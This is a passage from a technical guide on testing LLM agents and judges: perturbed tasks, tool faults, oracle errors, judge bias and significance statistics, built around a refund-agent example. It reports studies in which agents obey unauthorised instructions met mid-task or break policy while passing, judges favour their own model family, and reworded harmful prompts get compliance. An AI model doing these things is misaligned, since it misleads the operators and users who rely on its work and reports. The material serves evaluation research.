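Most of the errors in the experiments are milder than "incorrect" suggests. The model that writes them has to preserve every amount, date and verdict, so it mainly misspells words, changes capital letters or gives tools slightly wrong names. It may not change a policy's limit from 30 days to 300, because that would make a different decision correct.

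### Building an altered task

AgentPerturb makes each altered task in four steps:

1. **Selection.** A language model reads the original task and picks an input and a type of change that suit it. A task without tools, for example, can't have its tool descriptions altered.
2. **Editing.** A model rewrites that input in the style of its original author. It may not use words such as "fake" or "benchmark", which could give the change away.
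3. **Success criterion.** The benchmark's own grader usually still works, because it checks the final answer or state and not a particular sequence of actions. If information is missing, the criterion changes so that the agent has to ask for it, and a simulated user then supplies it.
4. **Verification.** A model that took no part in the editing checks that only one input changed, that the goal and the right answer are the same, that at least one path still leads there, and that the task runs. If any check fails, the pipeline discards the edit and makes a new one.

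One task asks how much enterprise value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The buyer pays 4.5 times the target's annual earnings, while the market values the buyer at 17.1 times its own. If X is the buyer's multiple, Y the multiple it pays and Z the target's earnings in millions of dollars, the answer is

(X − Y) · Z = (17.1 − 4.5) · 466 = 5,871.6

The edit removes 17.1 from a plan carried over from an earlier conversation. The number still appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open, and the request mentions holding the buyer's multiples constant, which hints that they matter. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, dismissed the hint as irrelevant and answered 4.5 · 466 = 2,097.0, which is the price of the acquisition rather than the value it adds.

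The adapted criterion for this task requires the agent to ask for the missing multiple, but a tester should also accept an agent that doesn't ask because it found 17.1 in the deck. Similarly, if the purchase date is missing from a chat summary, the shop's agent can look it up in the order record, which is a better source than the customer's memory. Testers should therefore list every acceptable way to recover the missing information before they run the test.

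APEX-Agents, the benchmark this task comes from, has no earlier conversations, so the editing model invents one and then alters it. If the agent doesn't get the intact conversation in the comparison run, some of the loss in performance may come from the extra text rather than the alteration.

### Results for ten models

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications, which an agent either passes or fails. Each model attempted every task once unaltered and once for each family of alterations, so each model made 300 altered runs per benchmark. The loss in the table is (C − P)/C, where C is the score on the unaltered tasks and P is the score on the altered ones.

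| Model | APEX-Agents, unaltered | Loss | Toolathlon, unaltered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
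| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |
| Average score | 70.3 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 26.4% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, but their ranking by size of drop differed between benchmarks. Kimi-K3 had the smallest drop on APEX-Agents but ranked in the middle on Toolathlon. GLM-5.2 dropped less than its predecessor on APEX-Agents but much more on Toolathlon.

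Models' scores on a general intelligence index correlated only weakly with how much performance they lost, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The three highest-scoring models lost less than half as much on average as the other seven. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, and one lost 4.4 percent on APEX-Agents while the other lost 46.6 percent.

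These figures are imprecise, especially for Toolathlon. GLM-5.2 solved 4 of its 25 unaltered tasks, and if it had solved 3, its loss would have been 41 percent instead of 56. Each model ran once per case, and the paper gives no margins of error for the losses. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 34.0 is puzzling because it would mean passing 8.5 of 25 tasks. The 25 Toolathlon tasks are the ones, out of 79, for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they may not be typical of the benchmark.

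The most harmful change depended on the benchmark. Among the five models with detailed results, altered procedures and redundant information did the most damage on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other change. A shop can't tell from either result whether its own agent is more vulnerable to a bad policy document or to vague customer requests.

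Xu and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity depends more on which input changes than on how it changes, but their appendix supports this only slightly. The average correlation was 0.45 between families that changed the same input, 0.37 between families that shared only the type of change, and 0.39 between families that shared neither. The 95 percent intervals for the differences between the same-input average and each of the other two both start at 0.00.

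### False tool descriptions and costly recoveries

For Hunyuan-3-High, small edits to the tool contract did more harm than large ones. Rewriting a tool's description, for instance to claim that a file reader opened only certain file types, lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a fake one by 4.3. An agent gets an error if it calls a missing tool, but it gets no sign that a description is false. Each group had only about 20 cases, so the rewritten descriptions led to a net loss of four successes, and the other two kinds of edit to a net loss of one each.

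Such descriptions are common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) surveyed 10,831 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, and found 3,449 cases where a parameter's description didn't match the tool's format or code. A tester should compare the refund tool's description with what the tool accepts before blaming the agent for misusing it.

Success rates also don't measure how many extra tokens an agent uses to recover. Hunyuan-3-High used 73 percent more tokens on average in successful altered runs than in successful unaltered ones, and achieved 44 percent fewer successes per million tokens. The median hardly changed, so the increase comes from a few very long runs, some of them loops. A shop that reports only the median would miss these runs, in which a customer waits while the agent tries one argument format after another.

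### What the failing agent noticed

Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27, the agent never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong. It briefly expressed doubt in two, and in one it identified a problem and then gave up. It never suggested that someone had altered its input. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and continuing with it.

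The audit covers only one model's failures, so it can't show whether agents that voice doubts recover more often. It includes just 10 failures from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by 41 points. Over 300 runs, a drop that size is equivalent to 123 complete failures. Partial credit may explain some of the gap, but the 10 cases are unlikely to represent all the losses.

### When tools return errors or wrong data

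AgentPerturb changes a tool's description but not its results. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) changes the results, with timeouts, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), partial responses, changed formats and stale data. It combines these faults with rewordings of the task and extends metamorphic relations from answers to actions. For example, two wordings of a booking request should leave the same booking in the system, even if the agent takes different steps.

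Across 1,280 runs, success fell from 96.9 percent with the original wording to 88.1 percent with the heaviest rewording. In a separate comparison of single faults, agents failed one of 80 runs with timeouts (98.75 percent success) and five of 80 with rate limits (93.75 percent). The tests used only 20 tasks, with two runs for each setting, and two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

In Gupta's results, faults lowered one agent design's reliability by 7.5 points and the other's by 10, exactly as much as the heaviest rewording did, although he writes that faults lower reliability more steeply. The simpler design, which alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults and needed 1.2 extra tool calls for each. The other design, which also reviews its own failures, recovered from 35 of 52 and needed 1.8.

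Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested 24 models with four trials per task. They disturbed the user's input with ambiguous, contradictory or irrelevant messages, changes of topic and questions that probe the limits of what is allowed. They disturbed the tools with failed calls, incomplete or wrong results, misleading notes and useless extra data. Accuracy fell by 20.8 percent on average. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 81 percent without disturbances, 72 percent with user disturbances and 61 percent with tool disturbances.

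That average does not predict losses in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues tuned their noise generator to harm a reference agent as much as possible. Some of the detailed results are also inconsistent. The paper lists o3's score on undisturbed delivery tasks as 39.0 percent beside the user-side results but 53.7 percent beside the tool-side results, a larger difference than many of the effects it reports.

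Both benchmarks and *AgentPerturb* find that disturbances lower scores for almost every model. Wang and colleagues also found little connection between reasoning ability and robustness, and *AgentPerturb* similarly found only a weak link between general capability and robustness. But the studies disagree about failed calls, which were the most harmful disturbance in *AgentNoiseBench*, while timeouts did almost no harm in *ReliabilityBench*.

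The likely reason is how long a fault lasts, since Gupta's timeouts can disappear when the agent tries again. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated temporary from permanent faults, and visible errors from wrong results that look normal. They also ran each model with a prompt warning that tools may fail. These are the success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Fault | Standard prompt | With warning |
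|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Wrong result, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Wrong result, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% |

Zhu and colleagues found that wrong results from tools were by far the most damaging fault, whereas Wang and colleagues found them less harmful than failed calls. The placement of the faults may explain the difference, because Zhu and colleagues put each one in a tool that the task depends on, and a wrong value does no harm if the agent never needs it.

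The warning helped some models much more than others, and for Claude it almost cancelled the effect of temporary errors. The wording of the error message also affects recovery. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, raised recovery from expired credentials to 84 percent by naming the login tool in the message instead of telling the reader to run a command. A tester should therefore copy the shop's real error messages instead of inventing them.

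### Checking that the task is still solvable

An agent's failure on an altered task is evidence about the agent only if the task can still be solved. Wang and colleagues require their disturbances to keep tasks solvable, but one of their examples may not meet this requirement. In it, a customer asks how many suitcases she may bring. Her reservation is in economy class and allows one, but the altered tool result reports first class and an allowance of three. Unless another lookup returns the true record or the customer mentions her cabin, the agent cannot detect the error, and "three" is a reasonable answer.

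Other benchmarks use stronger checks. Zhu and colleagues build each task as a graph of tool calls, group interchangeable tools, and enumerate the valid routes before a model writes the user's request. For *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) had people review every case to confirm that it had a recovery path and only one right answer. The best of the 12 models they tested still solved just 51.3 percent of the cases. AgentPerturb's verification by a language model is cheaper, but the verifier may wrongly mark a path as open.

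When faults are random, an agent that retries everything looks robust if the error happens to disappear on the next call, and a sensible agent can fail if the error persists. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore specifies in advance whether the agent should retry, switch to an equivalent tool, or stop and escalate. Tool failures lowered the score in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, although by default each call had a 40 percent chance of a fault, a much higher rate than that of most real tools.

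The evaluation excludes cases where the agent should stop, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. The shop needs those cases. When the refund tool is down, the right outcome is probably to pass the customer to a person, but an oracle that checks only for a payment would mark that as a failure.

Payments also make retrying risky. In *Bench2Robust*, a call that returns an error message never takes effect, so trying again is safe. But a real refund might go through before the connection times out, and a second call would then pay the customer twice. A useful test has the tool pay 60 dollars and then return a timeout. The agent should check the payment log before it tries again. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) also includes the opposite fault, in which a tool reports success after failing.

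### When the specification settles the right response

The rewritten confirmation rule already covers part of that case, since it doesn't let one agreement count for two payments. For other disturbances, the policy has to specify which source takes precedence. In an example from *CAGE-1* (2026), an agent that answers questions about employee leave finds an outdated policy page, a remembered exception for another employee and a stricter rule for the current employee's location. The current policy and the local rule prevail, and any request for an exception goes to a person. Once this order is written down, a tester can mark an agent wrong for relying on the remembered exception.

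Agents can break such an order without any attack. According to *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long policy documents, they sometimes follow a plausible instruction they come across during a task even though its author lacks the authority the policy requires. In the shop, this could be a colleague's note on a customer's order that reads "refund approved". If the policy reserves exceptions for managers, the agent should not pay the refund based on that note.

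An agent's use of an outdated policy is harder to judge if the agent has no other version. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose compliance team dropped an extra identity check for some applicants. While the new policy awaited approval, the agent kept retrieving the old one and applying the check. Internal auditors found the problem, which neither the agent nor its monitoring had caught. The agent was following the text it had been given, even though the institution no longer wanted that behaviour.

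To test the agent, a tester should supply both versions with their dates and a rule that the newer one applies. Replacing 30 days with 300 in the only copy, as for the mutation score, tests the test suite instead, because an agent that follows the changed copy should pay on day 31.

Even an unaltered policy can fail to settle what the agent should do. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 such gaps in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades, and it doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents allowed this and others refused, and both choices were defensible.

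The gaps affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1 percent of its runs on those seven tasks and 64.5 percent of its runs on the rest. Some of this difference arises because Cao counted a task as affected only if at least one run had failed. The gaps in the retail policy affected no tasks, because the tools blocked the disputed actions. A tester who finds a gap should therefore check what the tools permit before building a test around it.

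When the benchmark's maintainers revised the airline tasks, they changed the users' instructions and the expected actions but not the policy. In one task they allowed the upgrade followed by a flight change, and in another they required the agent to refuse it.

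## Deciding whether a reported failure is real

When a benchmark's maintainers change the expected actions for a task, a run that used to fail can pass even though the agent did the same thing. A reported failure therefore depends on the oracle as well as the agent. The agent may have broken a rule, the altered input may have changed the request, the oracle may have given the wrong verdict, or the specification may not settle whether the behaviour was allowed.

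### What each oracle can miss

| Oracle | How it could check a refund | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check by a program | The payment is 60 dollars | Anything nobody wrote a check for, such as a false promise in the reply |
| Final state | The database shows one refund for the kettle | A payment made without the customer's agreement |
| Full trace | A question and an answer come before the refund call | Whether the answer was a "yes" |
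| Metamorphic relation | Two wordings lead to the same decision | An agent that is wrong both times |
| Judge | The customer agreed to the amount | Whatever its input leaves out, and cases it misreads |
| Person | The same, with the policy at hand | Details in long runs |

Final-state checks are popular because they accept any route to the right result, but that includes routes that break the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had a judge review runs by three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successful runs contained at least one violation, such as misstating the policy or inventing a price. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61 percent. When only successes without violations counted, Mistral-Large-3 scored 16 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking 27 percent.

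Cao and colleagues read all 131 successes that the judge flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94 percent of them. Because this review covered only flagged cases, it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under test.

A state check can also contain bugs. To work out the correct final state, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database, runs the reference solution on it and leaves the result there. This does no harm in the benchmark's own runner, which has already read the agent's result. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a separate program that scored each run after the session had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. The agents appeared to succeed in 94.3 percent of 4,320 runs. Replaying their tool calls on a clean database lowered the success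 rate to 65.5 percent and changed which agent ranked first. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* examined ten widely used agent benchmarks in 2025 and found evaluation faults that misstate performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms.

Checks of the full trace have to specify how much variation they allow. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, has a strict mode that requires exactly the expected tools in the expected order, and a relaxed mode that permits other calls in between. Neither mode checks whether data from one call reaches the next, so an agent that looks up a toaster order and then refunds a kettle would pass both.

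*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* points out that a metamorphic relation misses failures if it is too weak and produces false alarms if it is too strong. For example, nearly every good agent would fail a test that required two replies to match word for word. If the test required only that both replies mention the refund policy, nearly every bad agent would pass.

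### What a judge needs to see

A judge can appear to detect faults that it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk, planted single faults in correct runs, and paired each faulty run with its clean original. In four of the six fault types, such as paying without checking eligibility, the agent's final reply did not change.

A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the clean originals just as often, because its input was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

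Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

which was zero for all four types. Across all 100 clean runs, this judge raised 33 false alarms.

The same model did much better when it saw every step and was instructed to check each one, flagging all 200 of these faults and none of the clean runs. But it still rarely compared the reply with the evidence. When Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to a correct reply, the judge always caught an apology that offered a voucher, but it caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. It passed a reply saying that a subscription had been cancelled, although no such subscription appeared in the run. A shop should therefore check the reply separately from the steps.

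Taking a majority vote over three samples from this judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain, mostly because the samples missed the same faults. A smaller model reached 99 percent recall only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and it could not tell good runs from bad.

Both models date from 2024, so current judges may do much better. The result for the reply-only judge should still hold for newer models, because no model can detect a difference that is not in its input.

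Mohammadi also found that planted faults can make a check look better than it is. A rule that tools be used in a fixed order flagged all 50 runs with a wrong tool and none of the clean runs, which all followed one script. On a real agent's runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the other checks had passed. Some of those 27 may have skipped a step, but others may be false alarms, so a tester should try any such rule on an agent's own runs before relying on it.

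### How often judges are wrong

Automated judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chat models for undesirable behaviour, a judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7 percent of verdicts, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9 percent. ASSERT's developers reported similar figures.

A judge can agree with a human on most answers and still raise many false alarms, because most runs are easy passes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, compared a judge with a human annotator on 855 answers. They agreed on 87 percent, but the judge flagged 287 answers as unsafe, and the annotator considered 112 of those safe. The judge missed only two answers that the annotator considered unsafe. Counting every flag as a violation would therefore have overstated the number of violations by more than 60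 percent.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they flagged good answers. For one of them, Fanar, the ratio was at least fourteen to one when its prompt contained no examples. Another judge's errors were mostly good answers flagged as violations. A team therefore has to measure which way its own judge errs.

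*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether models acknowledged that information was missing. On 50 answers, four AI judges from different companies approved between 66 and 84 percent, while two independent clinicians approved 52 and 70 percent. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The clinicians agreed with each other on 74 percent of the answers, so even experts did not provide a single standard.

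The results of adversarial tests are especially hard to judge because attacks can produce outputs unlike those on which developers validated the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that several safety judges performed close to chance under such conditions.

A tester can correct an overall failure rate if people have labelled a sample of runs, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Let p be the share of runs the judge flags, r the share of real violations it catches, and s the share of acceptable runs it passes. The standard correction is

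true failure rate = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of the shop's conversations, catches 90 percent of violations and passes 95 percent of acceptable runs. The corrected violation rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8 percent. The correction fails if the judge behaves differently on the new runs than on the labelled ones. It also doesn't identify which of the flagged runs are real failures.

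### Judges that favour their own family

Businesses often use one company's models for both the agent and the judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this matters when the judge only has to decide if an answer meets a stated requirement. They used requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas", and looked at answers that failed them. For each judge they calculated

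(share of its own failures that it passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A value of 1 means no favouritism. For instructions like the one about commas, 11 of 12 judges scored above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. For programming tests, GPT-5 scored about 20, although 97 percent of its verdicts were correct overall. Favouritism may not be the whole explanation, because a model that misreads a task and writes a faulty program may misread the task again as a judge. Either way, the judge passes the kinds of failures its own model is prone to.

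On a medical benchmark with more subjective requirements, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Some judges had the opposite bias. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, graded its own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

Afrasyab measured how this can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 gave overconfident answers in 14 percent of cases according to its own verdicts, the second-best result of four models. The figure was 30 percent according to judges from the other three companies, close to the worst. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, which explains part of the gap. Adjusting for this left a gap of about 10 points, but with only 50 conversations it could be chance for this one model.

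The bias can extend to models related to the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that all four model families received more support from their own family's judge than from other judges. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. *Play Favorites* (2025) found no family bias in Llama or Mistral models, so the effect seems to vary. Both studies used older models.

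In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias. Awuni and colleagues suggest the reason is familiarity. Text from a judge's own model family was much easier for it to predict, and this statistically accounted for 61 percent of the family effect.

In one study, 55.4 percent of the judge's verdicts reversed when the two answers being compared swapped places. This problem does not arise when the judge checks one run at a time against a rule, as is usual in specification tests.

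A judge from another company reduces favouritism, but different companies' models still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n judges with correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 · 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. A unanimous panel can therefore still be wrong. All four of Afrasyab's judges approved the same 31 answers, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

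### LEST, from 56 claims to 6 counterexamples

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much these errors can matter in a complete specification test. It describes LEST, a framework that treats safety claims in system cards as specifications, and applies it to the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The tests cover only self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias.

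A program extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers identified 56 of them as claims. They judged that 29 of the claims could be tested by prompting. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat. Six were about one component in isolation, such as a safety filter.

The researchers then searched SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe requests, and selected 97 that a model should refuse. They matched these to claims by hand, requiring each prompt to test what the claim stated and not just share its topic.

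They also decided which claims should be tested by checking for a refusal. One claim is that models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so an answer to a harmful request would be consistent with it.

| | All claims testable by prompting | Claims for which refusal is the right test |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 29 | 11 |
| Covered by a benchmark prompt | 17 | 9 |
| Confirmed counterexample | Not assessed | 6 |

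Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. LEST altered the prompts with seven operators to see whether rewording changed this. It picked prompts and operators at random and could apply several operators in a row. The counts below combine both models and are grouped by the last operator applied.

| Operator | Example | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "best place" becomes "nicest spot" | 50 | 4 |
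| Added adjective or adverb | "filter out" becomes "quietly filter out" | 32 | 3 |
| Deleted adjective or adverb | "wilfully sabotage" becomes "sabotage" | 33 | 1 |
| First to third person | "I can order" becomes "a person can order" | 1 | 0 |
| Third to first person | "someone" becomes "I" | 1 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | "death menace" becomes "death threat" | 95 | 8 |
| Changed identity | One religious group replaces another | 100 | 3 |
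| Total | | 312 | 19 |

Automatic filters checked the altered prompts for grammar, naturalness and similarity to the original, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 1,836. Both models responded to all of them, and three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal. The judges flagged 312 cases where a model had refused the original prompt but apparently complied with the altered one.

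The three researchers reviewed every flagged case. They first decided whether the variant kept the harmful intent of the original. It did in 88 cases and did not in 159. In the other 65, the intent was unclear or the researchers disagreed. They then read the answers in the 135 cases where the intent was intact or unclear. They found that 19 answers complied and 94 did not, and they could not decide on the other 22. All 19 came from variants that had kept the harmful intent, so 6.1 percent of the flagged cases were real failures.

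The alterations and the judges each caused many of the false alarms. Even among the 88 flagged variants with the right intent, people confirmed only 19 as real failures.

Repeating the tests would not have exposed this. Moshood and colleagues ran each flagged prompt four more times, and about 80 percent of the new answers again counted as compliant. Reruns also did not filter out bad alterations in the study by Cho and colleagues.

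### Why good variants can produce bad failures

Only 28.2 percent of LEST's flagged variants kept the harmful intent. A tester who hadn't looked at the flagged cases could reasonably have trusted the variants, because people found that 89.3 percent of a stratified sample of 150 kept that intent.

Both figures can be right, because variants that have lost their intent are more likely to be flagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 rewordings of the kettle request, a gate removed 95 of the 100 invalid variants. Suppose instead that the model should refuse the original requests, and that all 100 invalid variants get through because they have accidentally become harmless. The model rightly answers them, and the oracle reports 100 failures. If there are still 9 real failures among the valid variants, only 9 of the 109 reports, about 8 percent, are real, even though 90 percent of the variants were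 valid and the judge made no mistakes.

In general, if v is the share of valid variants, f the share of those that the model wrongly answers, and a the share of invalid ones that it answers, then

share of reported failures that are real = vf / (vf + (1 − v)a)

Raising v from 90 to 99 percent lifts the share of reported failures that are real to about 50 percent. Making the model safer lowers that share. If v stays at 90 percent and the model wrongly answers only 0.1 percent of valid variants, fewer than 1 in 100 reported failures are real. A gate that was good enough for an older model can therefore become useless for a safer one.

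The same problem arises in tests where the model should hold back for other reasons. Afrasyab audited 33 of his shortened medical messages and found that 14 still contained enough information to answer. A confident answer to one of those 14 may be good, but the test counts it as a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms from judges. If 5 percent of an agent's runs contained a fault, only about 9 percent of the flags from Mohammadi's reply-only judge would mark real faults. His step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. At that rate, only 55 percent of its flags would mark real faults.

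### How far to trust LEST's own numbers

LEST generated its variants with older text tools, including a small paraphrasing model and GPT-2, a 2019 model used to check how natural each prompt sounded. Only 66 percent of the sampled variants were understandable by the researchers' standard. When choosing the final set, LEST also started with the prompts that had gone through the most successive changes, and each change could shift the meaning further. A current language model would probably write better variants, so other tools may have a lower false-alarm rate than LEST.

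The 19 confirmed failures are not a complete count either, because nobody reviewed the cases that the judges had not flagged. About 3,100 of those cases involved prompts that a model had originally refused. If the judges overlooked real compliance in 1 percent of them, they missed about 31 failures, more than the study confirmed.

The claim counts depend on difficult human judgments. The researchers agreed well on what counts as a claim, but only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.457) on whether refusal was the right test for it. Other researchers might have reached a number quite different from 11.

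One of the six counterexamples also depends on a broad reading of its claim. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social bias, the model sometimes abstains when it could answer, but that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues read this as a claim about the model's outputs in general, so they counted a list of ethnic slurs, which the model gave in all five runs, as a counterexample. The list is a real failure to refuse, but in context the quoted words describe answers to BBQ's questions. On that narrower reading the list is not a counterexample, which leaves counterexamples to five of the eight claims.

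Four of the remaining five counterexamples depend on the same answer. All four concern claims about self-harm and mental health in Claude Opus 4.8, and the study confirmed only one failure by that model on this subject. That answer may well contradict all four claims, but one mistaken judgement about it would remove four of the six counterexamples.

These weaknesses affect the size of LEST's results more than the main lesson. Even if all 22 undecided answers were real failures, 271 of the 312 flagged cases would still not be confirmed violations.

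### A procedure for confirming failures

The shop could check reported failures of its refund agent as follows:

1. Test the oracle on runs with known results. A correct refund on day 29 must pass, and a run in which the agent does nothing must fail. A run that pays without asking must fail while its clean original passes. Scoring a run must leave the database unchanged, and a second scoring must give the same verdict. Chen used checks like these, and they detected all seven kinds of fault that he deliberately planted in scoring programs.
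2. Read the altered input before looking at the agent's response. The reader decides whether it still makes the same request and what the policy requires. Knowing that the agent paid could make a changed request look like a valid one.
3. Let a program compare dates, amounts and payments with the shop's records. This settles many cases without any judgement about language.
4. Give two people the rule, the input and the full trajectory, but not the judge's verdict. Each answers "violation", "no violation" or "unclear", and a third person settles disagreements. If they disagree about what the rule means, or the rule itself seems wrong, as in SpecEval's CPR case, the policy's owner decides.
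5. Run each confirmed failure again several times to learn how often it happens. A failure that occurs in one run out of ten still broke the rule that time.
6. Read a random sample of the runs that passed, because flagged runs reveal nothing about missed violations.
7. Report how many cases people confirmed, rejected and left unclear, along with the number of different rules and seed cases involved.

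If there are too many flagged runs to read, the shop should review a random sample. Picking the most striking ones would distort the estimate of the false-alarm rate, since a bizarre response often comes from a bizarre input.

Suppose the judge flags 40 runs, and people reviewing them confirm 9 as failures, reject 27 and can't decide on 4. If all 9 confirmed failures happen when the customer writes "yes" before the agent has named an amount, the shop has found one fault in how its agent handles confirmation, which it can trace to a sentence in its policy.

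## What the results say about sensitivity

A confirmed failure on an altered request shows that the agent broke a rule, but not that the alteration caused this. The agent may break the same rule just as often when the customer uses the original wording. *Sensitivity* is the difference in behaviour between a seed case and its altered version, beyond the variation between two runs of the same input.

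Suppose the agent handles seed case i correctly with probability pᵢ and the altered version with probability qᵢ. Its average sensitivity over n pairs is

δ = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

A tester sees only passes and failures, not these probabilities. If an agent handles the kettle request correctly 90 percent of the time, two runs of the same message will give one pass and one failure 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. Comparing the original once with a rewording that makes no difference would produce a changed verdict just as often, so one changed verdict is weak evidence of sensitivity.

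### A loss of four points

Suppose the shop collects 200 different refund requests, rewrites each as a curt message, and runs both versions once:

| | Rewording passes | Rewording fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 164 | 12 |
| Original fails | 4 | 20 |

The agent passes 176 originals (88 percent) and 168 rewordings (84 percent). If b pairs go from pass to fail and c go from fail to pass, the paired difference is

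(b − c)/n = (12 − 4)/200 = 4 percentage points

AgentPerturb reports the relative loss, which divides this 4-point drop by the original score, giving 4/88, or about 4.5 percent. Relative loss can make weak agents look fragile, because a fall from 20 to 16 percent is also a 4-point drop but a relative loss of 20 percent.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 16 pairs whose verdict changed. If the rewording has no net effect, each of these is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is

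p = 2 · (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1)/2¹⁶ ≈ 0.077

where the five numbers count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads in 16 tosses. This misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it doesn't show that the agent is insensitive. An approximate 95 percent interval for the loss runs from about zero to 8 points, so the rewording could be harmless or cause 8 extra mistakes per 100 requests. With twice as many pairs in the same proportions, p would fall to 0.007.

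Pairing each rewording with its original makes the comparison more precise because it reduces the noise that comes from some requests being much harder than others. Treating the 200 originals and 200 rewordings as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.25.

The paired difference can also miss effects that cancel out. If a rewording breaks ten requests and fixes ten others, the difference is zero even though 20 verdicts changed. To find out whether that is unusual, the tester can run the originals a second time. If about 20 verdicts change again, the rewording has no noticeable effect beyond the normal variation between runs. If only three change, the agent is probably sensitive to wording even though its average score stayed the same.

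### Measuring consistency

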